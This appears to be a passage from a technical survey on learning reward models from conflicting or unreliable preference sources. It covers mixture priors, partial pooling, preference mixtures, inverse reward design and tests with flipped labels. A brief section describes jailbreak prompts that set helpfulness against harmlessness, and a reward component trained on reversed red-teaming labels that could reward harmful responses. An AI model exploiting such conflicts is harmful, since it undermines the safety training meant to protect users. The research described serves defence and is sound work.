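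A prior has heavy tails when the analyst is unsure how wide it should be and models that uncertainty. Neuenschwander and colleagues mention that a normal prior becomes a Student t distribution when its unknown variance is given the usual inverse-gamma distribution. The Cauchy is the most extreme standard case of the Student t. The robust mixture is heavy-tailed too, because nearly all of its density far from the judge's estimate comes from the vague part.

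### Which source loses its influence

The mixture handles the example well if the human labels are right. But suppose a fault in the labelling interface swapped the two responses, so that 24 of the 40 people actually preferred X. The mixture still gives the judge a final weight of 2% and ranks Y first, whereas full trust and the power of 0.1 would both have correctly ranked X first. If the 24 votes had been recorded properly, the mixture's estimate would have been 0.68.

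The weight formula does not account for which source is reliable. Suppose the developer swaps their roles, making the 40 human labels the informative prior with a weight of 80% and treating the judge's 400 labels as new data. The weight on the human labels then also falls to 2%, because the formula measures only how badly the two sets disagree, and the estimate becomes 0.70. When the sources conflict strongly, the estimate from a mixture prior follows whichever one the developer treats as data, so the developer has to decide which source to trust before calculating anything.

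Treating the human labels as the data is reasonable when the goal is to predict human preferences and the developer has checked how people produced the labels. It's harder to defend for technical questions that 40 hurried annotators may understand less well than the judge. Repeated questions, attention checks or a few expert labels give evidence about the reliability of the human labels that the mixture doesn't provide.

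### What simulations of these methods found

Most testing of these priors comes from medicine, where a small trial in children might borrow information from a larger one in adults. In *Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Extrapolation of Treatment Effects*, Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues (2025) compared more than a dozen methods on simulated versions of six such cases. They varied the size of the new trial and the gap between the true effect in the new population and the earlier estimate.

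Borrowing generally raised power, the chance of detecting a real effect, but it also raised the rate of false positives. Fauvel and colleagues therefore compared each method with an analysis of the new data alone that was allowed the same false-positive rate. The differences in power were then usually small, which means much of the apparent gain had come from accepting more false positives. Some adaptive methods did noticeably worse than the analysis of the new data alone.

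When the old and new effects were consistent, borrowing from the old data lowered the mean squared error of the estimates. The benefit shrank as the effects moved apart, and the intervals could then miss the true effect much more often than their stated error rate. No method was best on every measure, but commensurate priors, which assume that the new effect lies around the old one at an unknown distance, gave the best balance when the prior on that distance was well chosen. A power prior with a fixed power did surprisingly well for estimation, given that it can't adapt to the data. Test-then-pool, which pools the data unless a significance test finds a difference, often did badly.

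These simulations estimated a single treatment effect, so they don't show which prior would work best for a reward model with billions of parameters. But the warning about false positives probably still applies. If the judge favours long answers, borrowing from it makes the developer more likely to conclude that people favour them too.

Zhang and colleagues describe a real case of this trade-off. A company was planning a study in China of a drug already tested in a global trial. It expected similar effects and wanted to give the global data a high weight, but had to cut the weight to 30% to keep the false-positive rate at 20%, so the weight no longer reflected how relevant the company believed the global data were.

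### Partial pooling across many annotators

With one judge and one group of people, the data contain very little information about how much sources typically differ. A developer with hundreds of annotators can measure it. Partial pooling uses that measurement to build a prior for each annotator out of all the others:

$$\hat\theta_j = \omega_j\,\hat\theta_j^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega_j)\,\hat\theta_{\text{all}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}.$$

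Here $\hat\theta_j^{\text{own}}$ is the estimate from annotator $j$'s labels alone, $\hat\theta_{\text{all}}$ is the average over annotators, $\tau^2$ is the true variance between annotators, and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of $\hat\theta_j^{\text{own}}$. As an annotator labels more examples, $V_j$ shrinks and $\hat\theta_j^{\text{own}}$ gets more weight in the combined estimate.

Suppose reliabilities average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and two annotators, one with 5 labels and one with 100, have each been right on 40% of the comparisons used to check them. The first has an $\omega$ of 0.21 and an estimated reliability of 0.68, while the second has an $\omega$ of 0.84 and an estimate of 0.46. Two correct labels out of five could easily be bad luck, so the first estimate stays close to the average, but 40 out of 100 suggests that the second annotator really is unreliable. Pulling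 estimates based on few labels toward the average remedies the unstable scores that Huang and colleagues found among MultiPref annotators with very few labels.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies partial pooling to ratings. The method leaves a shared reward model unchanged and fits a line for each person that converts its output into that person's scores:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_j\, r(x,y) + \beta_j.$$

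The offset $\beta_j$ captures whether someone scores everything high or low, and the slope $\alpha_j$ captures how strongly their scores respond to the reward. PEBS shrinks both towards the average.

The main test used 1,394 participants in PRISM, with between 6 and 144 ratings each on a 100-point scale. The reward model was a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. These are the typical errors (root mean squared error) in predicting held-out ratings:

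| Calibration | Typical error, in points | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | baseline |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with partial pooling (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting a separate line for each person, and shrinkage adds about a point and a half. Shrinkage matters more for people with few ratings. Separate lines need about 20 ratings per person to match the common line, while PEBS beats the common line from 5 ratings onwards. With about 3 ratings, PEBS does worse than the common line, so Raj recommends using the common line until a person has given 5 ratings.

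Demographic groups are a poor substitute for individual estimates here. Of six characteristics, only gender had a statistically detectable relationship with the offsets, and it explained under 2% of their variance.

PEBS is less useful for comparisons. A line with a positive slope doesn't change the order of one person's responses, so accuracy on pairs was 68.34% both with and without PEBS. Subtracting one score from another cancels the offset and leaves only the slope, which plays the same role as a trust coefficient. In a separate test, shrinking the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46% and shrinking the slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%, so most of the gain comes from the offsets, which comparisons remove. Raj reports a 5.7% improvement in the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs, but the median change was close to zero, so a minority of cases accounts for the improvement.

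The results on other data are mixed. The error fell by 9.66% on PluriHarms. On MultiPref, which has preferences on an ordered scale instead of continuous ratings, Raj's formula predicted an 18% gain, but the actual gain was 0.5%. In a test on HelpSteer2's coherence scores, grouped by prompt instead of by annotator, the method helped with one base model, Phi-3, but more than doubled the error with two others, Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B. These results come from a single workshop paper, so the size of the gains needs confirmation.

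Partial pooling with a normal distribution has the light-tail problem. The weight $\omega_j$ depends on how many labels a person has, not on how unusual the person is, so the estimate for someone with rare tastes and five labels moves towards the average by the same proportion as the estimate for anyone else with five labels. PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of people. Where minority raters matter, Raj recommends checking the effect on them separately, since people from underrepresented groups may also have fewer ratings. A heavier-tailed distribution of annotators would pull extreme individuals less towards the average, but five labels are still too few to identify those individuals reliably.

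### An existing reward model as the prior

Developers often start from a reward model that someone else has trained and adapt it to new comparisons. This uses the old model as a prior, even if nobody calls it one. The link is explicit when the developer penalises distance from the old rewards $r_0$:

$$L(r) + \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum (r - r_0)^2.$$

Minimising this is the same as finding the most probable reward under a normal prior centred on $r_0$ with standard deviation $s$. This prior has light tails, so the penalty is strongest when the new comparisons contradict the old model most. Replacing the square with the logarithm that corresponds to a Cauchy prior would penalise large changes less, so the model could adopt them more easily when the data support them well.

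Plain fine-tuning has no penalty, but the number of training steps has a similar effect. Suppose a model's single margin starts at the judge's value of 0.85, and the model trains only on the 40 human comparisons, using gradient steps of size 1 on the average loss. Its predicted share for X falls from 0.70 to 0.63 after one step, 0.53 after three and 0.42 after ten. Choosing when to stop is therefore much like choosing a power. A developer who always stops after three steps discounts the old model by the same amount whether it was right or wrong.

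Neither approach removes the old model's influence where there are no new comparisons. If the human comparisons cover only essays, fine-tuning may barely change how the judge rates poetry.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, tested a different way to build on an old reward in robotics. They keep the prior reward fixed and train a second network to add a correction:

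$$r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r_0(s,a)\big),$$

where $s$ is the robot's situation and $a$ is its action. The prior reward can be a rule written by hand, code from a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations. Cao and colleagues derive the method from a normal prior but replace the squared penalty with a hard limit, which keeps each correction between −1 and 1. Within that range the prior reward exerts no pull. Outside it, no amount of data can move the reward. Corrections can reverse the order of two actions only if their prior rewards differ by less than 2, which is two standard deviations on the scale used in the paper.

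The method worked well in one case of severe conflict. Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of a hand-written prior reward for Button-press, a simulated robot-arm task. A policy trained on the reversed reward alone learned nothing useful, but a policy trained with corrections learned from preferences succeeded 100% of the time. The correction network receives the prior reward as an input, so it could learn that low values went with preferred behaviour and invert the reward, much as a negative trust coefficient does. A scripted teacher generated the preferences from the task's true reward.

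When the new labels were at fault, a reasonable prior reward helped, though only up to a point. These are the success rates on Button-press when the teacher gave some wrong answers:

| Method | 10% wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences alone | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| With a hand-written prior reward | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| With a prior reward from a language model | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| With a prior reward from demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

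The experiments tested the reversed prior and the wrong labels separately. A network flexible enough to invert a bad prior reward can also invert a good one if enough labels are wrong, so the two results don't show that the method can identify which source is wrong.

Keeping the reward learned from demonstrations fixed and learning corrections to it also worked better than fine-tuning it. On Button-press, fine-tuning levelled off at 20% success, while the version with corrections reached 100%. Cao and colleagues blame the sudden change of training objective for this, so fine-tuning might do better when the old reward model was also trained on comparisons.

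A developer who wants an existing reward model to lose influence under conflict can apply the mixture idea to two models, one that starts from the existing reward model and one that has never seen the judge's labels. The developer reveals the human comparisons in small batches, recording the probability that each model gives to the next batch before training both on it. The product of a model's probabilities over all batches takes the place of $f_1$ or $f_2$ in the weight formula. The second model needs a sensible starting point, because an untrained network that makes wild predictions would make the existing model look better than it is, just as a vague prior that is too wide would.

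## Keeping several reward functions when one cannot fit

If two groups of annotators sincerely want different things, neither set of labels is wrong, and a developer who discounts one set is only choosing whose wishes count. The developer faces a similar problem when one source is wrong but nobody can tell which. In both cases, the developer can keep several reward functions and postpone choosing between them until the policy has to act. This takes more resources than fitting one reward function to the pooled data, so it helps to know first what the pooled fit produces when people disagree.

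### What a pooled fit measures

If both groups in the example of sources A and B are sincere, the pooled 65% is only the share of comparisons that detailed answers won. Every comparison has equal weight in that figure, regardless of how many comparisons each person made or how strong the preference was.

With more than two responses, the pooled fit follows a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which criterion they applied. The Borda count of a response $a$ is its average win rate against the set $\mathcal{A}$ of all responses:

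$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of labels that prefer $a$ to $b$. They prove that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, a flexible Bradley-Terry model ranks responses in exactly the order of their Borda counts. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show why. At the minimum of the loss, each response's average win rate in the data equals the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict, apart from a small regularization term. A higher reward means a higher predicted win rate, so the two orders must match.

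This rule can neglect a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of usefulness when the assistant mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it gains 3.2 points per user on average, but 80% of the labels mark the response without it as better. A regression on numerical ratings would recover the 3.2 if everyone used the rating scale the same way.

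The Borda count can also fail to rank first a response that beats every other one head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure among the known weaknesses that reward models inherit. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes. But everyone prefers B to C, so B's average win rate against the others is 70% and A's is 60%. The Bradley-Terry fit puts B first and predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

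Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who understand this have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60% group claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A, the group's favorite, would win. A data source can therefore benefit from misreporting when one reward function is fit to the pooled data.

### Near-copies change the ranking

A response's average win rate depends on which opponents it meets, so the ranking can change when the mix of responses changes, even if nobody's preferences do. Procaccia and colleagues test this with descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food. Their population has three types of annotator:

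| Share of annotators | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

Romance beats art 70–30 and loses to food 40–60, so its average win rate is 55%. Art beats food 70–30, so art averages 50% and food 45%. If we add descriptions that focus on restaurants, which everyone judges just like food, romance loses 40–60 twice and its average falls to 50%. Art wins 70–30 twice, and its average rises to 57%, which puts it first.

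The same thing happened when the researchers trained neural networks on 1,000 comparisons, with GPT-4o-mini writing the descriptions and playing the annotators. Adding the restaurant descriptions moved the highest reward from romance to art. A source that contributes many similar responses, for example because they all came from one language model, can therefore change how the reward model ranks responses even if every label is honest. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem, because the policy's own outputs often become the next responses to compare.

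The paper's remedy is to weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. Near-copies split one region, so adding a copy barely changes the total weight of that kind of answer. With these weights, the rewards for the three topics stayed about the same when the restaurant descriptions were added. However, the developer has to choose both the boundaries of the space and the embedding that defines distance, and the paper doesn't estimate how common near-copies are in real preference data.

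Weighting responses doesn't recover how strongly people feel. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average reward from pooled choices, even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited data. For example, two annotators would produce the pooled 65% if each had a margin of 0.62, but also if one had a margin of 20 and the other had a margin of −0.85. The average margin is 0.62 in the first case and about 9.6 in the second.

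### Recovering the average from response times

Recording how long people take to choose can measure how strong their preferences are. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence about two options accumulates as a random walk that drifts towards the better one at a speed $v$, the difference between their utilities for that person. The person chooses when the walk reaches a boundary at $+b$ or $-b$. The chance of choosing the first option is $\sigma(2bv)$, so the choices alone follow a Bradley-Terry model. Stronger preferences also produce faster decisions.

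The method turns each choice into an estimate of utility difference whose size depends on the response time. With the boundary $b$ set to 1, a choice made in 0.25 time units counts as a difference of 3.0, and one made in 1 unit counts as 0.16. Each estimate is very noisy, but Echenique and colleagues prove that the average is correct for any mix of preferences, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. They also estimate $b$ from the response times, assuming that everyone shares it.

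They also cite a 2025 result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang on how badly a method that sees only choices can do. In the worst case, the best option's average utility exceeds that of the option the method picks by a factor of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means that people choose their preferred option more consistently. The factor is about 2.5 at $\beta = 5$ and 5 at $\beta = 10$. It grows because consistent people give the same answer whether they care a little or a lot. With response times the factor falls to 1, if the drift-diffusion model holds.

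There is little evidence from real people. Echenique and colleagues used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later. They compared each method's estimate with the average of separate fits for each person. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without them, so the pooled fit was already very close without response times. The standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times. If they did, much of the recorded time would be spent reading, and a slow, careful annotator would look like someone with weak preferences. The paper's appendix discusses adjustments for both problems but doesn't show that they are enough for long chatbot answers.

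### Mixtures with hidden groups

A reward function that averages preferences across groups leads to the same answers for everyone, however well the average is estimated. To serve groups differently, a developer needs a reward function for each one. If the data show which group each label came from, the developer can fit one reward model per group, using partial pooling for small groups. If they don't, the developer can try to infer the groups from the labels with a mixture model.

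Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, assume that each label comes from one of $K$ hidden groups, each with its own reward $r_k$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big).$$

A small network called a router reads the prompt and outputs the weights $f_k(x)$, which sum to one. The score for an answer about tax law can then come mostly from one reward function, and the score for a joke mostly from another. Training maximizes the likelihood of the labels, with a penalty that keeps one reward function from getting nearly all the weight across prompts.

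The paper proves that a single Bradley-Terry model can't match this when groups differ. Its loss exceeds that of a model that is given each label's group by at least $2\rho K$ times the variance of the groups' preference rates, where $\rho$ is the smallest group's share. For sources A and B, this lower bound is 2 × 0.25 × 2 × 0.09 = 0.09, and the actual gap is 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15.

But a mixture is also fitted without information about which group each label came from. If a reward with margin 1.39 gets three-quarters of the weight and a reward with margin −1.39 gets one-quarter, the predicted share for X is 65%, the same as in the pooled fit, so the mixture fits this comparison no better. It can fit better only by capturing patterns across many comparisons. For instance, when one response is far more detailed than the other, a single reward that rises steadily with detail predicts near-unanimity,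 while the mixture's prediction levels off at 75%.

Even that pattern has two explanations. A mixture of two opposite rewards in a 3:1 ratio has the same likelihood as the flip model with a reliability of 0.75. A developer therefore can't tell from the mixture whether the second component represents people with opposite tastes or labels reversed by mistake.

Annotator names help a great deal here. If each person labels two such comparisons, the two-group model predicts that 49% will choose X both times, while a single group at 65% predicts 42%. A developer can use this by multiplying the probabilities of all of one person's labels before summing over groups:

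$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_i \sigma(m_{ik}),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the size of group $k$ and $m_{ik}$ is the margin that its reward gives to the response the person chose in comparison $i$. MiCRo's likelihood treats every label separately, so it can't use this information.

### Choosing a component and a number of components

After the mixture training, MiCRo's router knows only the prompt, which often leaves the user's wishes open. A second stage teaches it to read a stated context such as "provides clear and easy-to-follow instructions". For each training example with a context, the method raises the weight of the components that predicted the label well:

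$$\omega_k \propto f_k\, e^{-L_k/\tau},$$

where $L_k$ is component $k$'s loss on that example. The router then learns to reproduce these weights from the prompt and context. If two components start with equal weight and give the label probabilities of 80% and 20%, a $\tau$ of 1 would leave their weights at 0.8 and 0.2. Shen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001 or less, so in effect the router learns to pick the single best component. Fifty examples per criterion were enough for most of the gain.

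Choosing $K$ too low hurts more than choosing it too high. With too few components, the best one for each criterion became less accurate, while extra components mostly received low weights. But training the router takes more examples when there are more components, so the paper suggests merging components whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out data. The paper used five components for HelpSteer2, which has ratings on five criteria, and ten for RPR, a dataset in which each comparison comes with one of nine criteria, such as humor or factual accuracy.

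The components did specialize. On RPR, one agreed with 100% of the labels for clarity and 96% for factual accuracy, but only 35% of those for humor. Another agreed with 90% for creativity and 28% for clarity. These are the average accuracies with a 3-billion-parameter reward model underneath:

| Training data | Test data | Single reward | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 78.3% |
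| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| Merger of eight public datasets | RPR | 80.0% | 81.1% |

The 16-point gain on RPR comes from unusually severe conflict in the data. The researchers made a separate comparison for each criterion and removed those on which all the criteria agreed. A single reward model had to average the remaining comparisons, and it scored 33% on scientific rigor and 42% on factual accuracy, both worse than chance. When the training data came from the eight merged datasets, the single reward model did almost as well as the mixture. MiCRo's router also received the criterion for each test comparison, while the single reward model was trained only on labels without the criterion. Training one reward model with the criterion in its input would show how much of the gain requires a mixture.

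The mixture scored below the single reward on three of RPR's nine criteria, all related to creativity or storytelling, and on two of HelpSteer2's five. A version with an 8-billion-parameter model gained 22 points on RPR but less than one point on HelpSteer2.

Training doesn't specify what each component of the mixture should represent, so one of them may learn something harmful. Shen and colleagues suggest scoring each component on safety data and switching off any that gives high rewards to the rejected responses. Reversed red-teaming labels like those in Bai and colleagues' data could produce such a component.

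### Several experts inside one reward

PrefMoE, the robotics method by Yuan and colleagues, looks similar but does something different. It has four experts and a router that reads a whole trajectory $\sigma$ and gives each expert a weight $g_k(\sigma)$. The trajectory's score is the weighted average of the experts' scores:

$$\rho(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\,\rho^k(\sigma).$$

MiCRo averages the groups' probabilities, whereas PrefMoE averages the scores before they enter the Bradley-Terry formula. PrefMoE therefore gives each trajectory one score, which makes it a more flexible single reward function. If 80% of one group and 20% of another prefer the same trajectory, PrefMoE has to average the two groups' preferences, like any model fitted to pooled data. It can help only where annotators apply different criteria to trajectories that the router can distinguish.

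Yuan and colleagues trained it on labels from 100 crowdworkers for simulated walking and maze tasks, and from 10 annotators for a simulated robot arm. With a single expert the model is identical to an earlier one called PrefMMT, which makes the comparison clean. These are the average scores of policies trained on the two rewards:

| Tasks | PrefMMT (one expert) | PrefMoE (four experts) |
|---|---|---|
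| Walking and running | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Mazes | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm (success rate) | 73.4% | 74.6% |

More experts also mean more parameters, so the gain could simply reflect a larger model. Another experiment speaks against this. When the researchers held the number of comparisons fixed and varied the number of annotators, the two models scored about the same with 10 annotators, and the gap opened as the pool grew to 100. The larger pool was noisier as well as more varied, though, and PrefMoE copes well with noise: with an extra 30% of labels flipped, it kept 88% of its score and PrefMMT kept 74%. On opening a door, where annotators presumably agreed about what mattered, PrefMoE did worse, at 74.7% against 80.8%. (The paper's text and its table disagree about which model won on one of the two mazes.)

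Training also needs a penalty for unequal use of the experts. Without one, the router sent everything to one expert within 1,000 passes through the data.

### Finished rewards that contradict each other

A developer may have only finished reward functions, with no comparisons to fit. One might come from written instructions and the other from past behavior, as with Alice's flight request and her earlier bookings. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a probability distribution over possible true rewards in such cases, but multiplying likelihoods gives a poor one. Suppose each source reports the true weights with normal errors of standard deviation 1. Alice's request gives weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, and her bookings give −9 and −1. The posterior then centers on −5 for both weights, with a standard deviation that is 0.71 whether or not the sources agree. Each original weight is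 more than five standard deviations from the center, so the posterior nearly rules out both sets of weights that Alice might have meant.

They propose four properties that a better distribution should have:

- It should include rewards that take some weights from one source and some from the other, in case each source got different features wrong.
- It should include the trade-offs in between, such as caring equally about dollars and hours.
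- If both sources lead to the same behavior, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too.
- The behavior that each source recommends should come up about equally often, even if one source uses much larger numbers.

The first and third properties are in tension, because guarding against more kinds of error means including rewards that favor behavior neither source supports. This leaves the agent less sure of what to do.

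Their own method builds on inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. People who write reward functions usually test them in some environment and adjust them until the behavior looks right. The written reward $\tilde\theta$ is therefore good evidence about behavior in that environment and weaker evidence about anything else. Inverse reward design assumes

$$p(\tilde\theta \mid \theta^*) \propto \exp\big(\theta^{*\top} \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta}\big),$$

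where $\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta}$ is the average amount of each feature that an agent obtains when it optimizes $\tilde\theta$. People are more likely to write a reward if the behavior it produces is good by their true reward $\theta^*$.

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) applies this idea to two sources by mixing their behavior instead of their weights:

1. Draw a number $b$ between 0 and 1.
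2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Each comes from an agent that optimizes the first reward with probability $b$, and the second reward otherwise.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior, to find one reward that would produce the same average features as the whole set.
4. Repeat with new values of $b$ to build up a distribution of rewards.

Every reward obtained this way leads to behavior that is, on average, a blend of what the two sources recommend. An agent that follows any reward in the distribution is therefore guaranteed to do at least as well, by the true reward, as the worse of the two sources. This is the best possible guarantee of its kind, but it is weak if both sources are bad.

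Averaging the weights has no such guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, the best states under each source share a third feature that has no weight in either reward, but the averaged reward is highest in a state that lacks it. If that feature was important, say because it meant that nothing got broken, optimizing the average does worse than optimizing either source's reward.

A variant called MIRD-IF also simulates agents that optimize every combination of the two sources' weights. The main options compare as follows:

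| Method | Keeps behavior on which both sources agree | Includes mixed weights | Includes trade-offs in between | Balances the two behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the rewards | Yes | No | No | No |
| Normal errors | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| MIRD | Yes, even feature by feature | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Only if every combination agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Pausing before an irreversible step

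The point of keeping a distribution is to let the agent act where the rewards agree and hold back where they don't. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do this by choosing the action that maximizes

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\,0\big)\big].$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The second term measures how much the action would reduce the agent's ability to pursue each possible reward later. This penalty applies when the agent picks an action but not when it plans, so the agent can start on an ambitious plan and stop just before the step that would close off an option.

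MIRD and MIRD-IF were tested in a small grid world with a kitchen. The agent can turn flour into dough, and dough into either cake or avocado toast. It can also turn flour directly into pasta. None of these steps can be undone. One source gives cake a reward of 3, the other gives toast 3, and both give pasta 1. An agent that adds the rewards makes cake or toast. With MIRD, the agent makes dough, which both dishes need, and stops there. With MIRD-IF, it leaves the flour unused, because both high rewards might be errors, in which case pasta would be best. MIRD's behavior is the better choice only if the developer believes that at least one source is correct.

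When one source rewarded toast at 1 and the other rewarded cake at between 0.01 and 0.7, adding the rewards always led the agent to make toast. The larger reward determined the agent's behavior least often under MIRD and MIRD-IF, but these methods sometimes made the agent do nothing. The method that assumed normal errors was too cautious even when the sources agreed. When one source rewarded cake at 1 and the other at about 0.1, it assigned a probability of about 22% to cake being bad, and the agent did not bake.

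These results come from one toy environment with five random seeds. Each sample from MIRD requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning, which according to the paper could take too much computation in realistic settings. The paper's lasting value for language models is probably the four properties, which a developer can use to judge methods that need less computation.

### Average, worst case or ask

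Once the developer has several rewards, there are three common ways to act on them. The flight example shows how the first two work:

| Flight | Reward from her request | Reward from her bookings | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 | −82 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 | −47 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 | −56 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 | −82 |

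Averaging again picks the $2 flight, and so does maximizing the worst case. This compromise is lopsided, because Alice loses 5 points compared with her best flight if the bookings are the better guide, but 29 if the request is.

Averaging takes little compute and works with any reinforcement learning method, but the result depends on each reward's scale. Doubling every number in the first column changes the averaged choice to the $6 flight. In a Bradley-Terry model, the scale reflects how consistently a source chooses, so averaging gives more consistent sources more influence. That makes sense if the inconsistent source is careless, but not if it represents people whose views are just as legitimate.

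The worst-case rule protects whoever would lose most. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, applies it to groups of people by training the policy for the group it serves worst. The rule also depends on the scale of each reward, as well as on its zero point, which comparisons don't determine. If every number in the bookings column were 100 lower, the worst case would always come from that column, and the rule would book the $1 flight. A developer therefore has to set a common baseline first, for example by measuring each reward relative to that of a reference answer.

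The rule's bigger problem is a source that is simply wrong. If Alice's assistant made the bookings and they don't reflect her tastes, giving up the 29 points protects no one. The problem grows with the number of sources. If each of ten sources independently rates a good answer as bad 10% of the time, about 65% of good answers will get a wrong bad rating from at least one source. A policy trained on the worst case would then drift towards bland answers that no source rates badly.

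Scoring responses cautiously works better when the source that rates a response low is usually right. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this by combining Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons without marking which was which. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of values for each response instead of one number, and the range widens where the two criteria conflict. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. Scoring responses by the low end of the range greatly reduced how often the model preferred the jailbroken response. They tested only the preference model's choices, not a policy trained on them. If the harmlessness labels had been wrong, the same rule would have penalized good answers.

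Asking takes the user's time and is possible only when the action can wait, but it can remove the conflict. Suppose Alice gives an answer that has an 80% chance under one reward and a 20% chance under the other. Her answer multiplies the odds in favor of the first reward by four. If the first reward is right, about eight of ten such answers will favor it and two will favor the other, which leaves odds of roughly 4,000 to 1. A source that is wrong soon stops influencing the choice, whereas it would keep its influence forever under averaging or the worst-case rule.

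Alice's answers show only what Alice wants. When the rewards represent different groups of people, asking a user questions tells the assistant which reward fits that user, but not what to do when one answer has to serve everyone. A developer who trains a single policy for all users has to decide that, but can at least repeat some comparisons and check facts for the sources involved first, so that the policy isn't made needlessly cautious to accommodate a source that only needed correcting.

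## Testing a pipeline trained on conflicting sources

Almost every method described so far beat plain training in its own paper. Those results can't be used to rank the methods, because the researchers created the conflict in different ways and measured success at different points in the pipeline. To judge a claim of robustness, a reader needs to know what kind of conflict the method was tested on, how reliable the test labels were, and which simpler alternatives the researchers compared it with.

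### How researchers create the conflict

In most studies, researchers treat the labels in an existing dataset as correct and reverse a random share of them, so they know which errors they introduced. Uniform flips suit methods that assume a single noise rate, such as rDPO. They are also an easy test for every method, because the correct ranking remains the more likely label as long as the flip rate is below half.

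Luo and colleagues tested several methods in simulations with a known true preference and three kinds of flip. Random flips could fall on any comparison. Feature-dependent flips fell mostly on comparisons with high values of an irrelevant feature, and clear-cut flips fell only on comparisons with a true margin of at least 3.5. The table gives the average angle between the learned and true preference directions. The flip rates were 10% to 40% in the first two columns and 5% to 10% in the third.

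| Method | Random | Feature-dependent | Clear-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on correct labels | 8.6° | 8.8° | 4.5° |
| Plain DPO | 21.9° | 33.9° | 8.6° |
| rDPO | 21.9° | 33.9° | 8.4° |
| Dropping the worst-fitting labels | 21.9° | 33.0° | 5.4° |
| PLC-DPO | 21.6° | 33.1° | 6.4° |
| RW-DPO | 21.7° | 32.4° | 5.3° |

With clear-cut flips, dropping the worst-fitting labels removed about three-quarters of the added error. With feature-dependent flips, the best method removed only about 6%. rDPO barely changed the direction of the fitted preference in any column, though under random flips it brought the size much closer to the truth. A paper that reported only one of these columns could therefore reach a very different conclusion about which methods work than a paper that reported another.

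Reversing every label from one source favours methods that know which source each label came from and can assign negative trust. If the sources labelled similar prompts, the reversed labels look almost like uniform random flips to a method without that information. When Hosseini and colleagues replaced the adversarial expert with a random one on the running task Cheetah-Run, TriTrust-PBRL led other methods only in the second half of training. They also tested mixtures that break the method's main assumption, which more papers should do. When adversarial experts dominated, extra comparisons did not bring the improvement seen in other mixtures.

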